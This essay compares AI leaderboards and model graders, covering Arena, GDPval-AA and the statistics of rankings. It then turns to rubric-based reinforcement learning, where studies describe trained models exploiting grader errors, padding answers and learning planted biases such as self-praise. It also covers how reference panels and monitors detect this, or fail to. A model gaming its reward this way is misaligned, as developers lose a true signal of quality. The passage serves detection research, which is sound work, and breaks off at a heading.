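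Opus 4.8 stayed ahead of GPT-5.5 at the top of the ranking when a panel replaced the single Gemini grader. On 1 July, according to systems-analysis.ru, the original scale had Opus 4.8 at 1890 and GPT-5.5 at 1769, a lead of 121 points. At the June launch of v2, Artificial Analysis (2026) had them at 1638 and 1531, a lead of 107. These leads imply expected win rates for Opus 4.8 of 67% and 65%. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that the Gemini grader and the panel graded similarly.

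Ratings also moved when the model had not changed, because an Elo rating depends on which other models are in the pool. Fable 5, for example, started at 1818 in June and was at about 1756 in July. In early September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it samples comparisons and anchors the ratings to make them more stable as new models arrive.

The v2.1 revision also replaced the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit with Crowd-BT, a version that allows for unreliable graders. In its standard form, the chance that a grader prefers submission $i$ to submission $j$ is

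$$P(i \succ j) = \eta\,p_{ij} + (1-\eta)(1-p_{ij})$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the win rate that the ratings imply and $\eta$ is the chance that the grader reports the preference correctly. Suppose a model wins 85% of its comparisons with another. The plain formula puts it 301 points ahead. With $\eta$ at 0.9, the model attributes some of the losses to grader error, and the lead becomes 470 points. Artificial Analysis fits $\eta$ on past GDPval-AA judgments, which come from graders. Graders who consistently prefer polished slides to correct ones would look very reliable.

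The June scale set professionals' work at 1000, so its ratings could be checked against expert grades. A rating of 1531 implies that GPT-5.5 beats the professional about 96% of the time, and 1818 implies 99% for Fable 5. In GDPval, human experts judged that the best earlier model won or tied only about 74% of the time. Newer models are better, and Artificial Analysis gives them web access and up to 250 turns, which could explain part of the gap. The formula also extrapolates, since a strong model's rating may depend mostly on matches with other models. Still, 96% is so high that the model graders may well be more lenient than the experts. The current scale doesn't allow this comparison because it is anchored to another AI model.

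### Lining up two rankings

A team starts with the models that appear on both lists and discards any that don't match in version and setting. This removes more models than one would expect. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (max) is fixed at 1600 on GDPval-AA, while an October version with nearly the same name scores 1746, enough to win 70% of matches against the original. Reasoning effort, the amount of computation a model uses before it answers, matters as much. On the original scale, GPT-5 scored 1294 at high effort and 1000 at medium.

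According to Arena's changelog through 26 October, only three of the top fifteen GDPval-AA entries have exact counterparts in Arena's text ranking. These are Fable 5.1 at max, Sonnet 5.5 at xhigh and Opus 5 at max. Several of the others were too new or appeared only in Arena's coding and agent rankings. Opus 5.5 entered the text ranking at high effort, but its GDPval-AA entries are for the two higher settings, xhigh and max.

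The next step is to compute Spearman's rank correlation between the two orders. Arena's order from April 2026 and the July snapshot of GDPval-AA on its original scale have three clear matches:

| Model | Arena rank | GDPval-AA rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

With three models and a sum of squared differences of 2,

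$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{3 \times (3^2-1)} = 0.5$$

With three models, three of the six possible orders give a rank correlation of 0.5 or more, so chance alone would produce that result half the time. Even with ten models, a correlation of 0.7 is compatible with true values from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. A team needs at least a few dozen models before a year-to-year change in the correlation means much, so it may have to include older and weaker ones. Adding them raises the correlation between the two rankings, so the team should also report the correlation for the strongest models alone, with its wide margin of error.

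Many differences in rank are also not real differences. People often check whether two confidence intervals overlap, but this test is too strict. Kimi K3.1 Pro (1829 to 1883) and Qwen4 Max (1785 to 1833) overlap slightly. The better test compares the gap between the ratings with the combined margin

$$\sqrt{m_1^2 + m_2^2}$$

which is 36 points for margins of 27 and 24. The gap is 47, so the two models probably do differ. By the same test, none of the models in second to sixth place differs reliably from Opus 5.5 in first. To carry this into the correlation, a team can draw a random rating for each model from within its margin, rank the models, compute $\rho_S$, and repeat a thousand times. The spread of the results indicates how much of the number depends on near-ties.

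Noise also limits the correlation between the two rankings. If a repeat of the Arena ranking would correlate with the original at $r_1$, and a repeat of the expert ranking at $r_2$, then the two rankings will correlate at only about $\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$ even if they measure the same quality. With $r_1 = 0.95$ for Arena and $r_2 = 0.60$ for a small expert study, the limit is about 0.75. As the leading models get closer in quality, $r_1$ and $r_2$ both fall, and so does the correlation, even if the public and the experts have the same preferences.

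A team can check the graders directly by ranking the same models three ways, by public preference, expert grades and model grades, and computing the correlation between each pair of rankings. If the graders' ranking correlates more strongly with the public's than with the experts', the graders have probably learned the wrong standard.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2

The largest current disagreement involves two models from the same company. On GDPval-AA v2.1, Opus 5.5 leads Fable 5.2 by 36 points, which implies that it wins about 55% of their matches. That lead is within the combined margin of error of 37.5 points, so this is close to a tie. On the Remote Labor Index, however, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 about 21%.

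Converting the expert-graded success rates to Elo makes them comparable with GDPval-AA. Fable 5.2's success rate of 41.3% puts it 61 Elo points below the professional, and Opus 5.5's 21% puts it 230 points below. The 169-point difference implies that Fable 5.2 should beat Opus 5.5 about 73% of the time, whereas GDPval-AA implies 45%. Chance in the choice of projects is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since even with only 100 projects the margin of error on the 20-point difference in success rates would be about 12 points.

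If anything, the effort settings make the disagreement larger. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% at high effort, below the scores at both settings in the table above. At xhigh, it scored 1753 on GDPval-AA, 83 points behind Opus 5.5 at the same setting.

Model graders rate the two models nearly equal, or put Opus 5.5 slightly ahead, while human judges found that Fable 5.2 succeeded about twice as often. The graders could still be right, because the tasks differ. GDPval's requests are well specified and mostly call for documents, spreadsheets and slides. Freelance projects may require skills that GDPval hardly tests, and Fable 5.2 may have more of them.

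The two tests also count success differently. The index measures whether work is as good as a professional's, while GDPval-AA compares two submissions to each other. Suppose that among 100 projects, Opus 5.5 succeeds on 21 and Fable 5.2 succeeds on those and 20 more, so that on the other 80 both succeed or both fail. If a judge preferred Fable 5.2 on the 20 projects where only it succeeded and split the rest evenly, Fable 5.2 would win 60% of comparisons, not 73%. For Fable 5.2's win rate to fall to 45%, Opus 5.5 would have to win 55 of the other 80, perhaps because its failed work looked better. The difference in counting can therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

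The GPT-6 Astra result is also puzzling. It matched Opus 5.5 on the index, at about 21%, but it is outside the top fifteen on GDPval-AA, where the fifteenth entry has a rating of 1730. The model graders therefore rate Opus 5.5 at least 136 points higher, which implies that it wins at least 69% of its matches against GPT-6 Astra, even though the human judges found the two equally successful.

To test whether the rankings differ because of bad grading or because of different tasks, professionals could do a blind comparison of the two Claude models' submissions for 100 of the GDPval tasks. This would take about 180 hours. If they preferred Fable 5.2 in 70 of the 100 pairs, the model graders would be wrong. If they split about evenly, the graders would be right about these tasks, and the index would be measuring something else.

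### What can cause a gap

The most obvious cause is who votes. GDPval's experts have spent years in their professions and know which mistakes are serious. In preference studies by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, hallucinations (invented facts) were a primary factor in which of two comprehensive answers experts preferred, according to Artificial Analysis. A tenant who votes on a legal answer can't easily tell that a cited case doesn't exist. Artificial Analysis has since changed its version of Harvey's benchmark so that a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

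Arena rankings also depend on the voters' language. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* fitted a separate ranking to the Arena votes from each language family. Each of the top five models moved by 5 to 14 places on average, and Grok 4 fell to 52nd in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew. Rankings by task type varied much less and predicted votes no better than the overall ranking. That is a bad sign for Arena's occupational categories, which also group votes by question. But the votes are from 2025, and broad task types may hide differences that a narrower category, such as legal questions, would reveal.

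Easy prompts can hide differences between models. Nearly every current model can write a good, polite email to a landlord, so people vote based on taste. This would explain why Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 are one point apart on Arena. On GDPval-AA, graders rated Fable 5 above Opus 4.8 by 180 points at the v2 launch, and Opus 4.8 above Opus 4.6 by 271 points on the original scale. The scales differ, so the two gaps can't be added, but neither is close to a tie. Arena reports that its expert prompts separate models more sharply, as expected if easy prompts were narrowing the score gaps.

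Arena's text ranking also covers a different product. It ranks chat answers, while a GDPval submission is a file that someone has to open, check and use. Models take many steps to make such a file, and some take more than others. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra shares first place on the company's overall index but scores about 45 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on GDPval-AA v2. Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Fable 5.1. Since June 2026, Arena has also had a ranking that is closer to finished work, Agent Arena, which uses signals such as whether users download the files and how often they have to retry. If that ranking matches the expert results better than the text ranking does, the type of product explains part of the gap.

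Style and layout are the cause that matters most for graders, because a grader can learn them easily. Arena adjusts its chat rankings for style by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma\,(s_A - s_B)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the curve that turns a difference in strength into a probability, $\theta$ is a model's strength, and $s$ measures a feature of the answer, such as its length. The fit estimates $\gamma$, the effect of that feature on votes. If long answers win more often no matter which model wrote them, $\gamma$ accounts for the advantage, so it doesn't raise a wordy model's $\theta$. Arena has also studied whether emotionally expressive answers raise a model's rank, since newer models seemed to write more expressively than older ones.

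This adjustment doesn't change the votes themselves, so a grader trained on Arena votes could still learn to favor long and well-formatted answers, which win more often. A team that wants a warning about graders should therefore compare the experts' ranking with the unadjusted one. The distance between the adjusted and unadjusted rankings roughly measures how much of a style preference a grader could learn from the votes.

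Experts also reward layout. In the first GDPval results, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on formatting and slide layout and won overall, although GPT-5 was better at accuracy and following instructions. Model graders produced a similar split on AA-Briefcase, another Artificial Analysis benchmark, where they rated GPT-6 Astra above GPT-5.6 Sol on analysis but below it on presentation. GDPval-AA has only one verdict per pair, so weaker layout could explain some of Astra's 45-point drop there.

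Removing the formatting before experts or graders compare two submissions would measure how much formatting affects their verdicts. For a legal memo, a team could put both submissions into the same template and count how many verdicts change. This test doesn't suit tasks where the layout is part of the work. One GDPval task asks an audio technician for a one-page stage plot that shows where each musician, microphone and monitor goes, so a grader has to judge the layout.

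A team can find out which standard a grader has learned by collecting pairs on which the public and the experts disagree and checking whose preferences the grader matches. Overall agreement rates don't show this, because the public, the experts and the grader all agree on most easy pairs. A grader that matches the public on 70 of 100 disputed pairs has learned the public's standard, even if its overall agreement with experts is fairly high.

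### The case for arenas

Arenas can collect millions of votes and a daily supply of new prompts, which expert panels can't. With that many votes, Arena's margins are about 6 points, a quarter of GDPval-AA's. Because the prompts are new, a developer can't train a model on them in advance, whereas the 220 GDPval tasks have been public since 2025. Artificial Analysis doubled the share of private test material in its overall index in September 2026 to prevent gaming, and removed GDPval-AA from the index in October.

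Arena's voters also judge answers to their own questions. Someone who wants a wedding toast knows better than any professional which toast to give. For such requests, the public's preference is the right standard, and a grader that has learned it is working as intended.

Arena also corrects its data in public. It filters out votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into two-model comparisons, and found two new biases in those votes. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias to the fit, like the one for style.

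Whether the public has a single preference to learn remains doubtful. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users and compared it with the overall ranking. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation was 0.04, and 57% of users had correlations near zero or negative. With Elo scores, the average was 0.43.

These low correlations make the disagreement look larger than it is. Even an active user casts few votes for each of the many models on the site, so an individual ranking is mostly noise, and noise pushes a correlation toward zero. The same votes give a correlation of 0.04 with Bradley–Terry and 0.43 with Elo, which also points to noise, because Bradley–Terry gives an extreme score to a model that won the only two matches a user saw, while Elo moves it by just a few points. A fairer test would split each user's votes into two halves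 and check whether the halves agree more with each other than with the crowd. The study also found that a user's topics and writing style help predict which models they prefer, so some of the differences must be real.

Even modest differences matter for professional work, because professionals are a small minority of voters. If 95% of voters prefer model A by 55 to 45, and the other 5% are lawyers who prefer model B by 90 to 10, model A still wins 53% of all votes and ranks higher. A grader trained on those votes will also prefer A, and will be wrong for the 90% of lawyers who prefer B. Arena could reduce this problem by asking voters for their occupation and publishing lawyers' votes on legal questions separately.

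## Checking training gains with graders that were not used in training

Agreement studies and arena comparisons test finished models, but a developer can check earlier by re-grading a model's answers at any point during training. The training grader's score nearly always rises because the training algorithm optimizes for it, so the developer needs to know whether scores from graders not used in training rise too.

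### Re-grading the same answers

The developer sets aside a few hundred prompts. Every 20 or 25 training steps, the current model answers them, and the training grader and a reference panel of stronger graders score the answers. Both use the same rubrics, so any difference between their scores comes from the graders.

If the panel is always 10 points stricter than the training grader, the two scores still move in parallel. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Dropout* that a fixed bias in either grader can't make one score fall while the other rises. The warning sign is therefore the point where the scores start to diverge, whatever the initial gap. A panel whose errors change along with the answers could still cause a false alarm, so the developer should read some of the disputed answers before acting. As Yang and colleagues recount, Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023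 that when a model trains against a learned reward model, the reference score rises to a peak and then falls.

This check costs little compared with expert review. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model wrote about a million answers, 16 for each prompt on each pass. Checking 300 prompts every 25 steps would add about 6,000 answers. A panel of three graders would add under 2% to the number of gradings, although stronger graders cost more. If each panel grading cost 20 times as much as a training grading, roughly the ratio in the runs by Yang and colleagues, the panel would add about a third to the grading bill. A physician spending six minutes per answer would need 600 hours to grade the same 6,000 answers.

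### A weak training grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues, at Scale AI, applied this check to four training runs, two on medical questions and two on science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as its training grader and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive. All four runs trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and the settings were otherwise the same. The reference panel was GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

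All the weights in these rubrics are positive, so the rubric reward reduces to

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

For the training reward, $g_k$ is the training grader's verdict on criterion $k$. For the reference score, $g_k$ is 1 only if all three panel members decide that the criterion holds.

In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the training grader, the reference score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then stopped rising, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising until the end. A developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop. With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the two scores rose together.

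The outside check was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 graded the responses. When GPT-4o-mini was the training grader, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.214 before training to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the model lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores they list give about a fifth. When GPT-OSS-120B was the training grader, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that.

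### The exploitation rate

Two curves that part indicate that something has gone wrong, but not how much of the model's recent progress is false. Mahmoud and colleagues measure that with the exploitation rate, the share of newly rewarded criteria that every member of the reference panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, N_k\, J_k}{\sum_k w_k\, N_k}$$

$N_k$ is 1 if the training grader credits criterion $k$ now but did not at the previous check, 25 steps earlier. $J_k$ is 1 if all three panel members reject the criterion. The sums run over every criterion of every prompt in the check.

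Suppose a check on rent memos covers 100 criteria, all with the same weight:

| Training grader's verdict | Panel's verdict | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Credited at both checks | Any | 35 |
| Credited at the previous check only | Any | 5 |
| Credited at neither check | Any | 35 |
| Newly credited | All three accept | 9 |
| Newly credited | Split | 6 |
| Newly credited | All three reject | 10 |

The training grader newly credits 25 criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 10 of them, so the exploitation rate is 40%. Weighting the criteria can change this rate a lot. If the 10 rejected criteria were worth three points each and the other 15 one point each, the rate would be 30/45, or 67%.

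The calculation excludes the 35 criteria credited at both checks because they don't show what the model has just learned. It counts the six criteria on which the panel splits as legitimate credit, so Mahmoud and colleagues treat the rate as a lower bound on the true share of incorrect credits.

| Run | Agreement with the panel before training | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Exploitation rate during training |
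|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

At the start of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the grader wrongly credited about one criterion in ten. By the end, about two thirds of the newly earned credit was wrong. The same thing happened when Mahmoud and colleagues trained versions of the model 2 and 4.5 times as large, where the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

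The rate can also rise without any increase in bad credits. Suppose that at the next check on the rent memos, the panel again rejects 10 new credits, but the training grader newly credits only 15 criteria because the model has stopped improving. The rate rises from 40% to 67%. This may explain part of the rise under GPT-4o-mini, since the reference score had stopped rising. The cause of the rise hardly matters for deciding when to stop training, but it matters for judging the grader, so a developer should report the number of bad credits alongside the rate. GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many bad credits as GPT-OSS-120B.

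Mahmoud and colleagues used a model to sort 53,447 bad credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the grader gave full credit when the answer met only part of a compound criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer never stated, such as the reason behind a recommendation. In 29%, it accepted something related but different, such as a sentence about eviction notices for a criterion about notice of repairs. The proportions were nearly the same for both training graders and barely changed during training. A developer with a strong grader should therefore expect the same kinds of error, but fewer, and can reduce the first kind in advance by splitting compound criteria.

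### Gap and overclaim

Yang and colleagues ran a cheaper version of the check, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the only reference and GPT-4o-mini as the training grader. The check used different rubrics from training, so it measured whether the gains carried over to criteria the models had not trained on. They trained 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameter Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics and tested them every 20 steps.

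Two measures compare the training grader with a stronger grader. The proxy–gold gap is the training grader's score minus the stronger grader's. The overclaim fraction is the share of all criteria that the training grader accepts and the stronger grader rejects. If all criteria have equal weight, the gap equals the overclaim fraction minus the share of criteria that only the stronger grader accepts, so a small gap could result from large errors that cancel. The errors did not cancel here. At step 600 of the largest medical run, GPT-4o-mini, the training grader, accepted and Claude, the stronger grader, rejected 41.5% of the criteria, while the reverse happened for 2.5%.

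In that run, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's rose to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, Claude's score fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

The overclaim fraction includes every old mistake the training grader still makes, so it changes slowly. The exploitation rate covers only new credits and should change sooner, but it will be noisier because it depends on fewer criteria.

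Yang and colleagues then tried to slow the decline. Their method, Rubric Dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. In ordinary training, a model that opens every memo with a bulleted summary can earn credit for "well organized" at every step. If half of the criteria are dropped, it can earn that credit at only about half of the steps.

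Dropout does not change which answers the reward favors on average. It adds noise, and the noise is largest for answers that lead because of a single criterion. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's lead over the average answer is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $w_k\delta_k$ is the number of points by which the answer leads on criterion $k$. With $f$ at 0.5, a six-point lead that comes from one criterion has a variance of 9. A six-point lead made up of one point on each of six criteria has a variance of 1.5. Training should therefore learn broad improvements more steadily than single tricks. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, and their experiments do not establish it as the mechanism.

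| 8-billion-parameter model | Claude's score, steps 400–600 | Overclaim fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, no dropout | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical, 50% dropout | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, no dropout | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, 50% dropout | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The peak scores were about the same with and without dropout, so dropout mainly makes the later decline smaller. The science model still lost 16.4 points after its peak. The medical result is also within the noise between runs. Yang and colleagues ran 50% dropout twice on the 4-billion-parameter medical model, and Claude's score was 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. Without dropout it was 23.2%, so the second run shows no gain. The seven-point science gain is harder to attribute to chance, but it comes from one run per setting.

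### Why high agreement before training is not enough

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether developers could skip these checks by choosing a training grader that agrees well with stronger ones. They trained small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial rubrics with a dozen graders. Three frontier models then judged the graders' accuracy and the trained models' answers.

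Higher agreement did not reliably identify the best training grader. On the harder medical prompts, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B both had an F1 of about 0.76. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if most of the credits a grader gives are correct and it gives most of the credits it should. Training with Gemma produced some of the best models, while training with Qwen3 8B left the model worse than before. Agreement still helped identify very poor graders, since training with LFM2 24B, which had an F1 of 0.54, made the smallest model much worse.

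Plesner and colleagues also found that cheap graders often do nearly as well as expensive ones. Gemma 4 26B came within one point of the best grader on average, and grading with it cost 98.8% less than grading with the frontier models. They picked Gemma after seeing the results, so a project that picks a cheap grader in advance may not do as well.

This seems to contradict the damage that GPT-4o-mini did. One explanation, from a comparison of 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), is that how often a grader makes errors matters less than whether the model can learn to trigger them. In one of those studies, random errors reversed the reward on 40% of math questions, and the model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% without errors. In another, the checker for an arithmetic task accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from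 85.6% to 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

An agreement rate counts both kinds of error equally. Re-grading during training detects the second kind because it uses answers the model has since learned to write.

### How long an error can stay hidden

A developer also needs to know how long to keep checking. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by deliberately adding errors to a grader. Their reward is a normal rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever the answer has a chosen feature, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They know the score without the bonus, so they can locate the training step at which it diverges from the reward.

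Qwen3-4B was trained on two tasks, medical conversations and following instructions, with each of the four biases. It learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs, starting at step 68 in the medical run with blessings and at step 478 in the instruction run with self-praise.

The timing depended on how common the feature was in good and poor answers early in training. Wang and colleagues used the first 60 steps to compute an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a good answer has the feature with the odds that a poor answer does. For blessings in medical answers, the ratio was 1.02, so blessings were about equally common in both. For self-praise in instruction following, it was 0.53, so self-praise was less common in good answers. Ordinary learning therefore probably discouraged self-praise at first, which would explain why the model took longer to find the trick. There are only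 six such runs, but in both self-praise runs the trick started late and the ratio was low.

Once the model began exploiting a grader's bias, the feature that the bias favored became at least 40% more common within 100 steps in five of the six runs. A clean result at step 400 is therefore weak evidence about step 500, and checking every 20 to 25 steps leaves a few chances to react.

Reading the training logs can also reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues built an AI agent that compares early answers with late ones. It sees the answers and the total scores but not the planted bias. Its estimates of when the exploitation began were off by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors that examined one training step at a time missed three of the six cases, probably because a slightly self-satisfied answer looks normal until one sees that every answer has become like that. The comparison includes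 only runs in which the model exploited the bias, so it doesn't measure false alarms.

### A correct grader can still reward worse work

A reference panel that uses the training rubric can't detect what the rubric leaves out. To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel's models to compare answers from the trained and original models, first with the rubric and then without it. They used the medical run that had looked healthy, which was trained with the stronger grader.

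The graders preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 2.91 for conciseness and 1.02 overall. They also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

The likely cause is that the rubrics give far more weight to including content than to avoiding errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight was for things an answer should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. After weighting, the first change adds 13.4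 points to the reward and the second subtracts 0.2.

It is easy to accidentally write a rubric that bad answers can pass. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. To prevent this, one model writes bad answers that pass the rubric and another repairs the rubric, for up to seven rounds before training starts. The repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go.

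*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a 2026 study with three training runs per setting, found the same reversal in medicine. After training, the model's score on the usual HealthBench rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether an emergency referral is clear, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

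According to the study, the loss comes more from adding up points than from the criteria themselves. An answer that misses the most important decision can make up the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. The researchers recovered about a third of the loss by grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, and awarding a group's points only if the answer met every criterion in it. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation may account for some of the rest, since grouping can't penalize a fault that no criterion mentions. Adding penalties for such faults to the groups raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1.

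A developer can test for this weakness before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. Training with a rubric that responds this way encourages the model to pad its answers.

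Graders without a rubric are also unreliable as a reference. In the same study, two such graders preferred the untrained medical model in 66% and 94% of pairs. In science, one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. In writing, both almost always preferred the trained model. A developer should use several graders without a rubric and ask people when those graders strongly disagree.

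The three measurements together help locate the problem:

| Training grader's score | Panel's score with the rubric | Panel's preference without the rubric | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Flat or falling | Original model | The model exploits the grader's errors | Use a stronger grader or stop earlier |
| Rises | Rises | Original model | The rubric omits something important | Rewrite the rubric or how it adds up |
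| Rises | Rises | Trained model | Real improvement, or errors that all graders share | Have experts check a sample |

### An indicator that needs no grader

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose the self-internalization gap, a warning sign that needs no panel. It compares how the model writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

The developer gives the model a prompt together with its rubric and collects ten answers. Then it computes how probable the model finds each of those answers, once with the rubric in view and once without. If training is working, the model should need the rubric less and less, because it already writes the kind of answer the rubric asks for. The gap is

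$$\Delta = \frac{1}{nK}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\big[\ell^{\text{prompt}}(o_{ij}) - \ell^{\text{rubric}}(o_{ij})\big]$$

where $o_{ij}$ is the $j$th answer to prompt $i$, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word). Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts ($n$) and 10 answers each ($K$). Suppose the average log-probability is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.0 without it. The gap is −0.2, so a typical token is about 82% as likely without the rubric. A gap near zero means that the model writes about the same either way.

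In all four runs, the gap closely followed the reference score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under GPT-4o-mini, the gap stopped closing partway through training, as the reference score stopped rising. In the medical runs with the larger models, the gap peaked at the same step as the reference score in one and 75 steps earlier in the other. However, stopping when the gap peaked helped only slightly. It lost 0.13% of the reference score, compared with at most 1.8% for training until GPT-4o-mini's score was highest.

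The method works because the model already does much better with the rubric. The original medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in its instructions and 0.25 without it. The answers it writes with the rubric are therefore a stable target that the training grader's errors don't directly affect.

With GPT-OSS-120B as the grader, the self-internalization gap kept closing until the end of the medical run, even though graders without a rubric preferred the original model. The gap can therefore replace the panel as a warning that the grader is failing, but it does not reveal that the rubric is incomplete.

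### Small models, single runs and shared errors

The models in these studies are small (1.7 to 32 billion parameters) and much weaker than the panels that checked them. A company training its strongest model may have no stronger grader. Gupta and Joshi cite a grader that, without an answer key, rejected 68% of a weaker model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. If panels behave the same way, they will work worst on the models whose training most needs checking.

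Most of the results also come from a single training run per setting. Mahmoud and colleagues calculated how much their results would vary with other prompts, but lacked the computing budget to repeat the training. The drop in quality on medical rubrics is the best supported result because it appeared in three runs per setting and at two model sizes in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, while the exact exploitation rates lack comparable support.

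The panel may also be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using macro-F1, which averages the F1 for passes and for fails. The members scored 79 to 81, and GPT-OSS-120B, one of the training graders, scored 80, so they were about as accurate as the grader they were checking. Some of the 15–28% exploitation rate under GPT-OSS-120B may therefore come from the panel's mistakes, and the rate is a lower bound only if the panel seldom rejects good work unanimously. The comparison with experts also used answers from the older models GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, which had not been trained against these graders.

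Requiring three graders to agree helps less than it seems to, because graders often make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers where the better one was known. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The sample-size correction for correlated items also applies to graders, and it makes these three equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine graders was equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and all nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items.

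Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between frontier graders from different companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier graders and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five such small models to six frontier graders doubled the effective number of independent graders, but raised the accuracy of the majority verdict only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The best three frontier graders alone reached 93.3%.

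Shared errors can make the exploitation rate too low as well as too high. If a trained model learns a confident tone that the training grader and the panel both mistake for accuracy, the panel accepts the new credits and the rate stays low. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, a model that had learned to praise itself on the instruction task scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that uses a model as its grader, while a model trained on the same task without the bias scored 8.5. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the self-praising model scored lower, at 23.7 against 33.3. An outside grader can therefore reward the same fault that the training did, and only people who review the work without knowing which model wrote it can catch an error that every available grader shares.

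## Asking experts to review work that a grader has passed

A team can check a grader by mixing model work that the grader has passed with human work that professionals accepted in the past, then asking blinded experts which pieces they would accept. If the experts accept far less of the model's work than of the human work, a passing grade is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. This check is slow, and few researchers have done it. The most careful example is a study of software work that METR published in March 2026.

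### Maintainers review code that passed the tests

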